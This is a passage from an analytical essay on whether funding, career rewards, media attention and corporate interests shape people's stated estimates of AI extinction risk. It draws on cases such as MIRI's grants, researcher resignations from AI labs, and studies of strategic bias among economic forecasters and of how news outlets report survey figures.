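How far the estimate has to fall before this happens depends on the donor. For the foundation that counted only people alive today, the break-even point was 0.25%. A group that had put the risk at 10% could halve its figure with little danger to its budget, but a hundredfold cut, to 0.1%, would take it below that point. A group that began at 99% might attract more money by coming down to 50%, because the same work would then remove more risk.

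The group's official view can survive even if everyone is honest. A researcher who concludes that the risk is tiny will probably leave, and the group will replace them with someone who thinks it is serious. The remaining staff can then report their sincere beliefs year after year, while those who leave take with them the strongest evidence that the group's case has weakened.

Some groups can reduce the pressure by broadening their subject. MacArthur's final grants included $3.1 million for five organizations to work on the safety and security problems of expanding nuclear power as a response to climate change. Those problems would need attention even if nuclear war became very unlikely. Reserves also help, because an organization with two years' spending saved doesn't have to please donors right away.

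### Fear of offending the funder

In late 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, an early-career researcher, gave the best-known account of financial pressure in the field. She and Luke Kemp had written a paper arguing that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe methodology. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree, and the published text was the 28th version.

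Cremer said the two of them had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. Some colleagues, often senior ones, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. They warned in private that critics of the field's central figures might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other researchers thanked the pair for saying what they would not have dared to write themselves.

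Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fears were justified. Their account is good evidence that people were afraid, but it doesn't show that a funder punished anyone. The paper criticized the field's methods and assumptions, and Cremer describes no pressure to state a higher probability. Still, a scholar who is afraid to criticize the methods behind an estimate might also hesitate to publish a much lower estimate.

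William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear of their experience. He said he was keen to fund thorough criticism of the movement's ideas and invited people who wanted to write it to contact him. Other readers praised the reply. It offers some reassurance, though a young researcher might reasonably wonder whether grant reviewers felt the same way.

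Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance and policy, said in late 2024 that the funder turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw. He said the reasons varied widely, and that most guesses he had heard about why it rejected particular projects were wrong. Often his team thought a project was good but better suited to another donor. He also said Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI posed a global catastrophic risk.

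If that is right, a low estimate doesn't disqualify an applicant, but applicants with low estimates may still not have the same chances as others. Comparing their chances would require knowing how many of them applied and what happened to their applications.

In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that Open Philanthropy's openness mattered less than the preferences of Good Ventures, which by his estimate provided about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. He thought that someone could easily lose a grant by publicly criticizing Moskovitz, and that criticizing Open Philanthropy was much less risky. Muehlhauser disputed the 95% figure. But he confirmed that Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy, and said that his team had found other donors for such work. This was the discussion's clearest example of a donor's preferences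 affecting grants, and it concerned party politics.

### The case of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, is a useful test of the simple charge that higher estimates bring more money. Its leaders are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and its conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff over several years helped persuade them to take up AI risk.

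When MIRI sought a large grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics to assess MIRI's recent research. They found most of it unimpressive. One summary compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years and instead gave $500,000 in total, "despite our strong reservations".

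Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's pessimism slightly in MIRI's favor. It noted that MIRI seemed to assign "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents", and thought it useful for some people in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. But this did not outweigh its doubts about MIRI's research.

The grants then grew:

| Year | Grant for general support | Period |
|---|---|---|
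| 2016 | $500,000 | not stated as multi-year |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years |

Open Philanthropy said it increased its support for MIRI in 2017 mainly because a leading machine learning researcher had reviewed one MIRI result very positively (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). It was still skeptical of the research as a whole, but thought it had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. In 2020 a committee set the grant amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as before. The 2020 grant and money left from the 2019 grant covered roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021 (MIRI, 2020), so losing Open Philanthropy's support could have seriously damaged MIRI.

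The 2020 grant seems to have been the last of the series. By then MIRI had another large donor, an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and again in 2021. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists this investor above Open Philanthropy among its largest donors. Gifts from 2020 and 2021 allowed MIRI to go six years without a fundraiser.

During those years its public position became starker and its work changed. MIRI wound down most of its technical research and turned to warning the public and policymakers. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research. MIRI (2025) repeated the central claim of a book by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares: if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".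 (This is conditional on someone building it, so it isn't quite a p(doom).)

In 2024 MIRI wrote that raising money for its new strategy might be easier or harder than raising it for research, and that it couldn't tell how many former funders would support the change. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years, so it could take that risk. A group with only three months' money might have been more cautious about what it said.

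Yudkowsky believes that Open Philanthropy's money pushed the field in the opposite direction from what Sacks alleges. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, he argued that Open Philanthropy and its circle held mistaken views about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to ruin everything, and that those views "were in control of funding". He asked readers to prove him wrong. Muehlhauser, however, says he has personally believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under roughly current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, although he is more agnostic once he gives weight to other people's views.

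When MIRI finally held a fundraiser in December 2025, it raised $3.4 million toward a $6 million target. This was its best result ever, and $1.6 million of it was a matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together the gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

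Moskovitz's gift came after MIRI began warning more forcefully, so a critic could say that he paid MIRI for doing so. But MIRI had adopted its position years before the gift and had been spending its savings on it since. MIRI doesn't report why he gave. He may have admired how well the book reached the public, or, like Berger, he may have concluded that people who expected rapid progress in AI had been right.

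## What a high estimate pays and costs in a career

Grants pay people's wages, so for most people in these fields the reward for taking a catastrophe seriously is a job. They often start with a book or an introductory course, move on to fellowships and job boards, and end up at a safety organization or an AI company.

### Where an estimate affects entry

Open Philanthropy funded part of this route, and its program descriptions give some idea of whom it wanted. In 2018 it gave scholarships to two AI researchers as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified" people, according to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*. Its *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* describes flexible support for work and study on that subject. Its *century fellowship 2022 cohort* describes two years of support for people who want to work on challenges that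 could affect the long-term future.

None of these descriptions mentions a probability. Someone who thought AI was harmless but feared engineered pandemics could have qualified for either of the programs about the long-term future. "Value-aligned" is vaguer. It usually means sharing the funder's goals. A selector might take a very low estimate as a sign that an applicant doesn't share them, but the wording alone doesn't show that any selector did.

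Applicants' own choices may matter more. In an invented example, 1,280 students take an introductory course. Half put the risk at 10% and half at 1%. To get a job in the field, a student has to apply for a fellowship, look for work and accept an offer. At each step, half of the students who said 10% continue, but only a quarter of those who said 1% do. As a result, 80 students from the first group and 10 from the second take jobs. Their mean estimate is 9%, compared with 5.5% for everyone who took the course, even though no employer asked for an estimate.

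Employers probably also select people by their estimates, more for some jobs than for others. An engineer with almost any estimate can do good work testing models for dangerous abilities, but a spokesperson for MIRI could hardly do the job while believing that the risk was 1%.

The early rewards are modest by the standards of the technology industry. The 2018 scholarships totaled about $159,000 for two people over two years, or roughly $40,000 a year each for tuition, fees, living expenses and travel. The Atlas Fellowship offered talented high school students a $50,000 scholarship and an 11-day program. That is a lot of money to a teenager, and it could draw them toward a subject they would otherwise have ignored.

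AI companies can pay much more. In February 2026, shortly after investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) By May the valuation was $965 billion, so a holding worth $1 million in February could have been worth about $2.5 million. Scholarships and shares aren't salaries, and a fair comparison would need two job offers to the same person.

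Worried people don't have to take the lower-paid job, however, and for those with the right skills, the best-paid opening may well be at a company building AI. Joe Carlsmith led an Open Philanthropy team that investigated how soon powerful AI might arrive and how bad it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that the career advice group 80,000 Hours has for years encouraged people who want a big impact to work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026.

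### How colleagues can raise an estimate

People who work together can influence each other's estimates without anyone giving an instruction. The five people at the invented institute put the risk at 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, a mean of 18%. If the person at 50% is the director, and the other four each move a quarter of the way toward the director's figure, the mean rises to 26%. If the director is instead one of the people at 5%, the same deference lowers the mean to about 15%.

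Departures can raise the average almost as much as deference. If nobody defers, but the two people at 5% come to doubt that the work matters and leave, the average of the other three is 27%. An outsider who saw only the averages couldn't tell whether people had left or had deferred to a worried director.

Status could matter too. If colleagues treat a high estimate as a sign that someone has faced the facts, and a low one as a sign of naivety, people near the middle have a reason to give higher figures, at least when others are listening. At a company that prizes optimism, they would have a reason to give lower ones.

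For safety organizations, much of this is conjecture. Muehlhauser describes deferring to other people's views, but doing so made him less certain of doom. Cremer and Kemp's colleagues feared the consequences of criticizing senior figures. That fear would make deference more likely, but it doesn't show that deference changed anyone's estimate.

Coxon described a different shared fear at AI companies, the fear of competitors. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him on what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which he said can help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, colleagues can talk one another into exaggerating the threat from competitors, which encourages people to build AI faster.

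The best-documented of these effects is departure from AI companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, thezvi reports. When worried people move from companies to nonprofits, the average estimate can fall at the companies and rise at the nonprofits even if nobody changes their mind. Researchers may also leave safety groups because they no longer think the risk is large, but this remains a plausible guess, since such departures are unlikely to make the news.

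### What three resignations cost

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten. He may have lost less than that.

The risk he took is good evidence that he meant what he said. At his estimate of about 80%, the $2 million in equity was worth only about $400,000 to him in expectation, if he thought the catastrophe would come before he could spend the money. Someone who privately thought there was no danger would have been risking the full $2 million, five times as much, and so would have been less likely to do it.

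Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of AI development. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended more than $2 million for it in 2025, according to amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter that supports Sacks's criticisms. His reputation for having risked his own money probably helped him to be heard. But when he refused to sign, the prospect of a later career was a poor substitute for a guaranteed $2 million.

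Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time. He was 75 and had already won the Turing Award, so he had less of a career to lose than a young researcher would, and less need of the fame a warning could bring. Astral Codex Ten counts him among the experts with no ties to a major AI company, but that became true only when he resigned.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and none of his shares would have vested until he had been there for six. Astral Codex Ten says he likely gave up millions of dollars. That could be right for a full equity package, but he would have had to keep working there to collect it, usually for several years.

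He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he started work in 2023. In his resignation thread, he accused both companies and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. Such a ban would probably reduce the value of his remaining shares, so he was arguing against his own financial interest.

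Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked toward human-level AI, thinks the press got the story backward and that Coxon was a committed believer who entered the industry to change it from within, then timed his exit for maximum effect. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a profile in Hindustan Times, partly supports this by reporting that Coxon read Bostrom's book on superintelligence at school. But Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and stayed after a friend who thought pretraining was dangerous tried to talk him into leaving it, which is odd for someone trying to slow the industry down. A former OpenAI colleague also remembered him as a "normal researcher".

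Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, and they quickly spread his statements. Sacks has emphasized their help. It is evidence of how the message spread, but Coxon could have been equally sincere without it. He hopes to do work like Kokotajlo's, so he may eventually earn his living by warning the public.

He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Giving up his shares makes it more likely that he believes this forecast, but it doesn't mean he knows more about the future. People who resign are also a biased sample of insiders, because someone equally frightened who stays until their shares vest may never tell the public.

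### Whether companies use fear as marketing

A different charge is that AI executives voice fears of extinction because it helps their companies. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described several versions in his October 2026 reply. Talk of danger might make a product sound powerful, and therefore useful to businesses, or it might distract from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular version, it persuades governments to let only a few large companies build advanced AI.

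Alexander's best evidence is the dates of the first warnings. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an analysis by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, collects later statements by the same people that are also relevant to the charge.

| Executive | Early warning | AI company afterward | Later emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2013: debated how to prevent a catastrophe with Yudkowsky and others | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | October 2024: a long essay on AI's benefits |
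| Elon Musk | 2014: called AI "our biggest existential threat" | Co-founded OpenAI in 2015, later xAI | Continued to warn |
| Sam Altman | February 2015: called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Co-founded OpenAI ten months later | November 2023: said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct" |

Amodei's warning is the better evidence, because it came eight years before he started his company. Altman's came only ten months before he started his, and in his 2015 post he already asked for regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". Such regulation might have appealed to him if he was already thinking of starting a company.

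Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of conference researchers, most of them academics, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun and has warned about AI since 2023. This evidence shows that worry doesn't depend on a company salary, but showing that the two groups are equally worried would require asking both the same question.

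Lovely asks why so few technology leaders encourage fear of extinction if it serves their industry. When he wrote in December 2024, Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who explicitly said that AI posed an existential risk. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, while his company's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB-1047, the California safety bill.

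This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot. It is weaker evidence against the narrower charge, because a business that sells chips to everyone gains little from limits on who may build AI, while a leading developer might gain a lot. A developer could also oppose one safety law and welcome another that burdened its rivals more. The softening Lovely saw in Altman and Amodei did not last. In September 2026 the leaders of competing AI companies agreed that development should slow down, while Huang called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

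Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express fear privately. An employee of a leading AI company told Lovely much the same about the founders, after discussing the subject with them in "very private settings", and thought their concern was usually genuine. These are informal reports from insiders, but comparing public with private statements is the right test, because a sales pitch should be at least as frightening as what executives say in private. Both reports count against strategic exaggeration.

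When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but didn't mention his 2015 warning about human extinction, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That omission would be odd if he wanted to frighten legislators into protecting OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend Altman and have no reason to, since they want people to fear AI whatever its executives say.

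The blogger thezvi argues that companies trying to spread fear wouldn't discourage their own staff from talking about extinction. But Anthropic can't be discouraging this very strictly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

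A newer version of the charge includes nonprofits. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that stories of AI doom raise the value of Moskovitz's donated Anthropic shares, which help pay for METR's evaluations of Anthropic and for the training of journalists. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. The claim that doom stories raise the share price is the weak part of the argument, because Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, months before Coxon's resignation put extinction on front pages.

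The replies don't rule out mixed motives. An executive who has feared AI since 2013 can still choose when to mention it, and to whom. Coxon wrote that Anthropic understands the risks but feels compelled to race because it believes someone less careful would otherwise get there first. By that reasoning, the more dangerous AI is, the more the world needs Anthropic, so the company could profit from the argument even if Amodei sincerely believes it.

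Separating conviction from salesmanship would require comparing what an executive tells investors, staff and legislators in the same month. The expected stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic may make this easier, since American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main business risks in writing.

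## How competition for attention favors extreme figures

Economic forecasters have reason to seek attention, because press appearances bring clients to their employers. Anyone can check their forecasts within a year or two, so economists have been able to study how wanting publicity affects what forecasters say. This is much harder to do with p(doom).

### Sharing the prize for being right

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who get publicity for being right but share it with everyone who made the same forecast. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that one outcome has a 90% chance and the other 10%, and those who name the right one split a prize of 100. If all of them name the likely outcome, each expects to win 0.9. A forecaster who alone switches to the unlikely outcome will probably be wrong, but would keep the whole prize if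 right, and so expects to win 10.

Others will then switch too, and each switch reduces the reward for naming the unlikely outcome. The switching stops when ten people name it, because everyone then wins 1 on average. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of winning 10, and each of the other 90 has a 90% chance of winning about 1.11. Ten forecasters now publicly predict something they all consider improbable, even though nobody's beliefs have changed.

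The forecasts are still informative as a group, because 10% of the forecasters predict the outcome that has a 10% chance. If forecasters care only about publicity, the share predicting each outcome matches its probability, however many outcomes are possible. Someone who hears all 100 forecasts can therefore work out the true odds, but someone who hears only the ten dissenters on television will think the unlikely outcome is almost certain. Strategic reporting in this model does the most harm when the media amplify the dissenters.

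Most employers also want accurate forecasts. If naming the unlikely outcome lowered a forecaster's expected pay by 1, only about five of the 100 forecasters would name it. The more a forecaster's income depends on publicity, the further from the consensus they should be willing to go.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth for the year ahead, made by 129 firms and published in the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from press attention, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 points for industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for their own planning.

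The independents were not consistently more pessimistic or optimistic than the others. In five of the six types of firm, forecasts above and below the consensus nearly canceled out, leaving an average difference of less than a tenth of a point. The evidence therefore supports a reward for unusual forecasts in either direction rather than for pessimism.

Departing from the consensus also made forecasts less accurate. Among the 38 firms with long records, only one was more accurate than the consensus over the whole period. None of the four firms that beat it in the first half did so again in the second.

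Laster and colleagues admit that this evidence of strategy is indirect. Independent forecasters may be overconfident, or people with eccentric views may be more likely to set up their own firms. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that professional forecasters respond too strongly to information that only they have and too weakly to information that everyone has, which makes their forecasts differ more than their beliefs do. The pattern did not appear in forecasts made without strategic incentives. This is good evidence of strategic reporting among economists, but the study did not cover people who estimate the risk of extinction.

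### Looking competent and getting lucky

A forecaster who wants to seem well informed may instead have an incentive to stay close to the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyzed both this motive and the desire to win a contest in *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006).

Suppose a forecaster, like everyone else, initially expects growth of 2%. She then sees private evidence pointing to 4% and gives the two figures equal weight, so her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume she is honest will infer that her evidence pointed to 4%, and will later judge her by how close that figure was to actual growth. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would prefer them to think her evidence pointed to 3%. She can create that impression by forecasting 2.5%.

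Clients who know about this temptation can allow for it, which leaves her forecasts imprecise but not biased toward the consensus. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest instead exaggerate how much they disagree. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines these motives in a single model that researchers can fit to real forecasts.

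A podcast host may want an AI researcher whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe is unusual, while a hiring committee may be more comfortable if the same researcher's estimate is close to its own. The committee's preference would push a high estimate down in a department where most people say 2%, and a low one up at an institute where most say 20%.

People rewarded for a correct extreme forecast may be poor forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that people who consider all the evidence rarely predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare, and that those who do predict them are more likely to be relying on intuition.

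In an invented example, a crash happens once every 20 years, and 80 of 100 forecasters are careful while 20 are impulsive. The careful ones predict 10% of crashes and give a false alarm in 1% of other years. The impulsive ones predict 40% of crashes but give a false alarm in 30% of other years. When a crash comes, eight forecasters of each kind will have predicted it. If those 16 become famous, half of the newly famous forecasters will be impulsive, although only a fifth of the profession is. The careful forecasters are right in about 95% of all years, and the impulsive ones in fewer than 70%.

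Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments and in The Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. One economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

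NYU Stern's *Prof. Christina Fang on experts who make bold economic predictions* quotes Fang as saying that people who correctly predicted extremely good or extremely bad outcomes were likely to be less accurate overall.

Three years is a short record, and average accuracy isn't always the right measure. In the example, the impulsive forecasters predict four times the share of crashes that the careful ones do. An investor who could listen to only one forecaster should choose an impulsive one if missing a crash costs more than about 18 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The ratio could be far higher for an existential catastrophe, so a poor average record is a reason to doubt the exact probability a forecaster gives, but not enough reason to ignore the warning.

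The argument is also much weaker against someone who has been right many separate times, because luck is an unlikely explanation for such a record. Denrell and Fang's result is a good reason for caution about the people whose forecasts of AI progress impressed Berger if their reputation rests on one bold prediction.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analyzed tens of thousands of forecasts made over about two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Experts who were more in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident and less accurate. Those who explained events with one big idea also did worse than those who drew on many, though a single big idea makes for a more decisive interview.

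Tetlock found a correlation between fame and overconfidence, which doesn't show whether producers choose overconfident guests or fame makes guests overconfident. The first would amplify existing views, while the second would change what people believe. The finding also doesn't imply that famous people overestimate danger. Overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so the finding applies as much to someone who completely dismisses a risk as to someone who is certain of doom.

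### When nobody can collect the prize

In the publicity model, forecasters are rewarded only after the outcome is known. If the unlikely outcome is human extinction, nobody who predicted it would be alive to receive the reward. Taken literally, the model therefore implies that all 100 forecasters should predict survival if they want publicity, although they might wait decades for it.

Laster and colleagues mention an alternative that fits extinction forecasts better, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card file in which journalists once kept phone numbers. Reporters and decision makers who want a range of views call people they know to hold extreme ones, so an extreme forecaster gets attention immediately, whether or not the forecast proves right. If the hypothesis is true, these forecasters should be consistently optimistic or pessimistic, so that reporters know whom to call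 for each view.

With this kind of reward, the mix of public predictions no longer has to match the odds. If every television debate needs one alarmed guest and one calm guest, and each side shares half of the total reward, publicity seekers will split evenly between the sides whether they privately think the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 0.1%. An audience that took the even split as a guide to expert opinion would be misled, because the split results from how producers arrange debates.

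A guest at either extreme can benefit, because the reward comes from having few rivals for the same slot. If most researchers say 5%, a reporter may want to hear from the one who says 90% and from the one who says the whole idea is nonsense. (Climate contrarians have had plenty of press attention for the second reason.)

However, the two extremes don't affect an average equally. Imagine 100 people who all believe that the probability is 5%. To get attention, ten start saying 0% and ten say 90%. The mean of the stated estimates rises to 13%, because there is much more room above 5% than below it, while the median stays at 5%. In Laster and colleagues' model, too, competition is guaranteed to leave the average forecast unbiased only if the possible outcomes are distributed symmetrically. The median is therefore a safer summary than the mean for estimates collected from interviews and podcasts.

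People who estimate the chance of extinction this century may also predict what AI will be able to do next year. Even when nobody can score the first forecast, they have some reason to be careful, because they could lose their audience if several of their short-term predictions are badly wrong. But that reason holds only if journalists check earlier predictions before inviting someone back.

### What makes people click

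News organizations choose which estimates to publicize partly by what they think will interest their audience. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 article on how incentives shape how psychologists portray human nature, editors favor negative, large and unexpected events. A warning that AI could kill everyone meets all three criteria, at least for people hearing it for the first time.

The best evidence on readers comes from experiments by Upworthy, a website known for clickable headlines. Between January 2013 and April 2015, it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 53,699 headlines from the 12,448 experiments, out of 22,743, that met its criteria. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the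 click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

These effects are real but small. An average headline got about 139 clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy showed it, so one more negative word would add about three clicks. That difference might matter to a site with millions of readers, but it would be very unlikely to make an unknown researcher famous.

Words associated with fear reduced clicks, which Robertson and colleagues had not expected. When the share of such words rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a click fell by 0.7%, while a similar rise in words associated with sadness increased the odds by 0.7%. Words associated with anger had no clear effect. The most common negative words in the headlines were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are much milder than predictions of human extinction.

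Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may influence what people share more than what they read, because sharing is public and reading is private. That could matter for stories about extinction, which often spread through social media, but their data covered only clicks. They also caution that Upworthy was not a typical news source. Its headlines got fewer clicks in later years, perhaps because readers tired of the style.

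Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* that references to group identities added to the effect of negative language. But they used the same Upworthy archive, so their result is not independent confirmation.

*Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) measured physical reactions to news stories in 17 countries on six continents. On average, participants had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and more variable heart rates during negative stories than positive ones. The difference was not statistically significant in every country. It also varied so much from person to person that the researchers concluded there was a large audience for positive news, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ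 widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*.

A later replication gave weaker support. *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study in the Netherlands, found only "suggestive evidence" that negative news raises skin conductance. Participants reported feeling more aroused by positive news than by negative news.

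All of these researchers compared bad news with good news, but a 5% chance of extinction and a 50% chance are both bad news. An experiment could test whether the higher figure attracts more readers by randomly assigning people to versions of the same article with different estimates. No such experiment seems to have been published, so the claim that the public rewards a higher p(doom) is still a reasonable guess based on comparisons of good and bad news.

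### From a survey to a headline

There also seems to be no content analysis from 2025 or 2026 that tracks which estimates of AI extinction risk news outlets report, or how often they quote worried and unworried experts. The evidence from newsrooms is mostly individual accounts.

Brett Neely edits much of NPR's reporting on AI. In *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough and exciting*, broadcast in October 2026, he said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had sped up coverage and greatly increased audience interest. He didn't think it had changed how NPR covered the subject. The week after the story broke, he edited a conversation about why people fear for humanity, which tried to separate exaggeration from real grounds for concern. He also wanted to report on current harms, not only on "whether or not we're building Skynet", the murderous computer system in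 the *Terminator* films.

When the host asked whether his team ever looked like a "doomer desk", Neely replied that AI was already causing disruption, while many of its benefits were still theoretical. If that is typical, some of the gloom in AI coverage comes from reporting on current events, and would exist without any demand for frightening probabilities. (NPR had announced a grant for its AI coverage that same week, so audience interest was not the only encouragement to do more of it.)

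Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 announcing that researchers thought there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The figure was the median answer in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which invited about 20,000 AI researchers and received 2,778 responses. The question was about the probability that AI would cause either human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

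The headlines repeated the 5% figure but changed its meaning by leaving out disempowerment, although a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control is different from one in which everyone is dead. They also presented 5% as what researchers in general "think", when it was only the median answer, which would be the same whether the researchers in the upper half said 6% or 90%.

The headlines also left out the roughly 86% of invited researchers who didn't take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer such emails from strangers. She suspected that those who answered were more junior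 or keener to be heard. Neither of them can know how the missing answers would have changed the median. The median might be too high if many people refused for Dietterich's reason, but researchers who were simply busy could hold any view.

Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to find out whether AI researchers were concerned about existential risk. She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

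Stories skeptical of the danger can be exaggerated in the same way. Scientific American's headline says the survey exaggerates the risk, but the line beneath it says only that the survey "may have been biased". The article reports criticisms along with Grace's answers to them, and it offers no better estimate to show that 5% was too high.

This was amplification. The researchers had already given their answers, and no headline could change them. Even a reporter who never misquotes anyone can greatly alter what an audience hears by choosing whom to interview or how to summarize a group. The ten people with sincere estimates from 0.1% to 50%, introduced earlier to explain selection, could produce any of these figures:

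| What the reporter presents | Estimate the audience hears |
|---|---|
| The median of all ten | 3.5% |
| The mean of all ten | 9.5% |
| A debate between the most and least worried | 25% on average |
| Interviews given in proportion to each person's estimate | 32% on average |
| Only the most worried person | 50% |

The debate's average is more than seven times the median, even though it looks like the most balanced of these choices. This is again because estimates can't go below 0%, so a guest who says 0.1% can't offset one who says 50%.

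Ng claims that attention also changes what people say. If so, the ten estimates themselves would change, and counting headlines can't show whether this happens.

### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock and also gets the attention it attracts, whereas people who give estimates in surveys usually gain little from the publicity. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Bulletin in 1945, and it introduced the clock on its cover in 1947 to represent how close humanity was to destroying itself. In January 2026 the Bulletin set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before.

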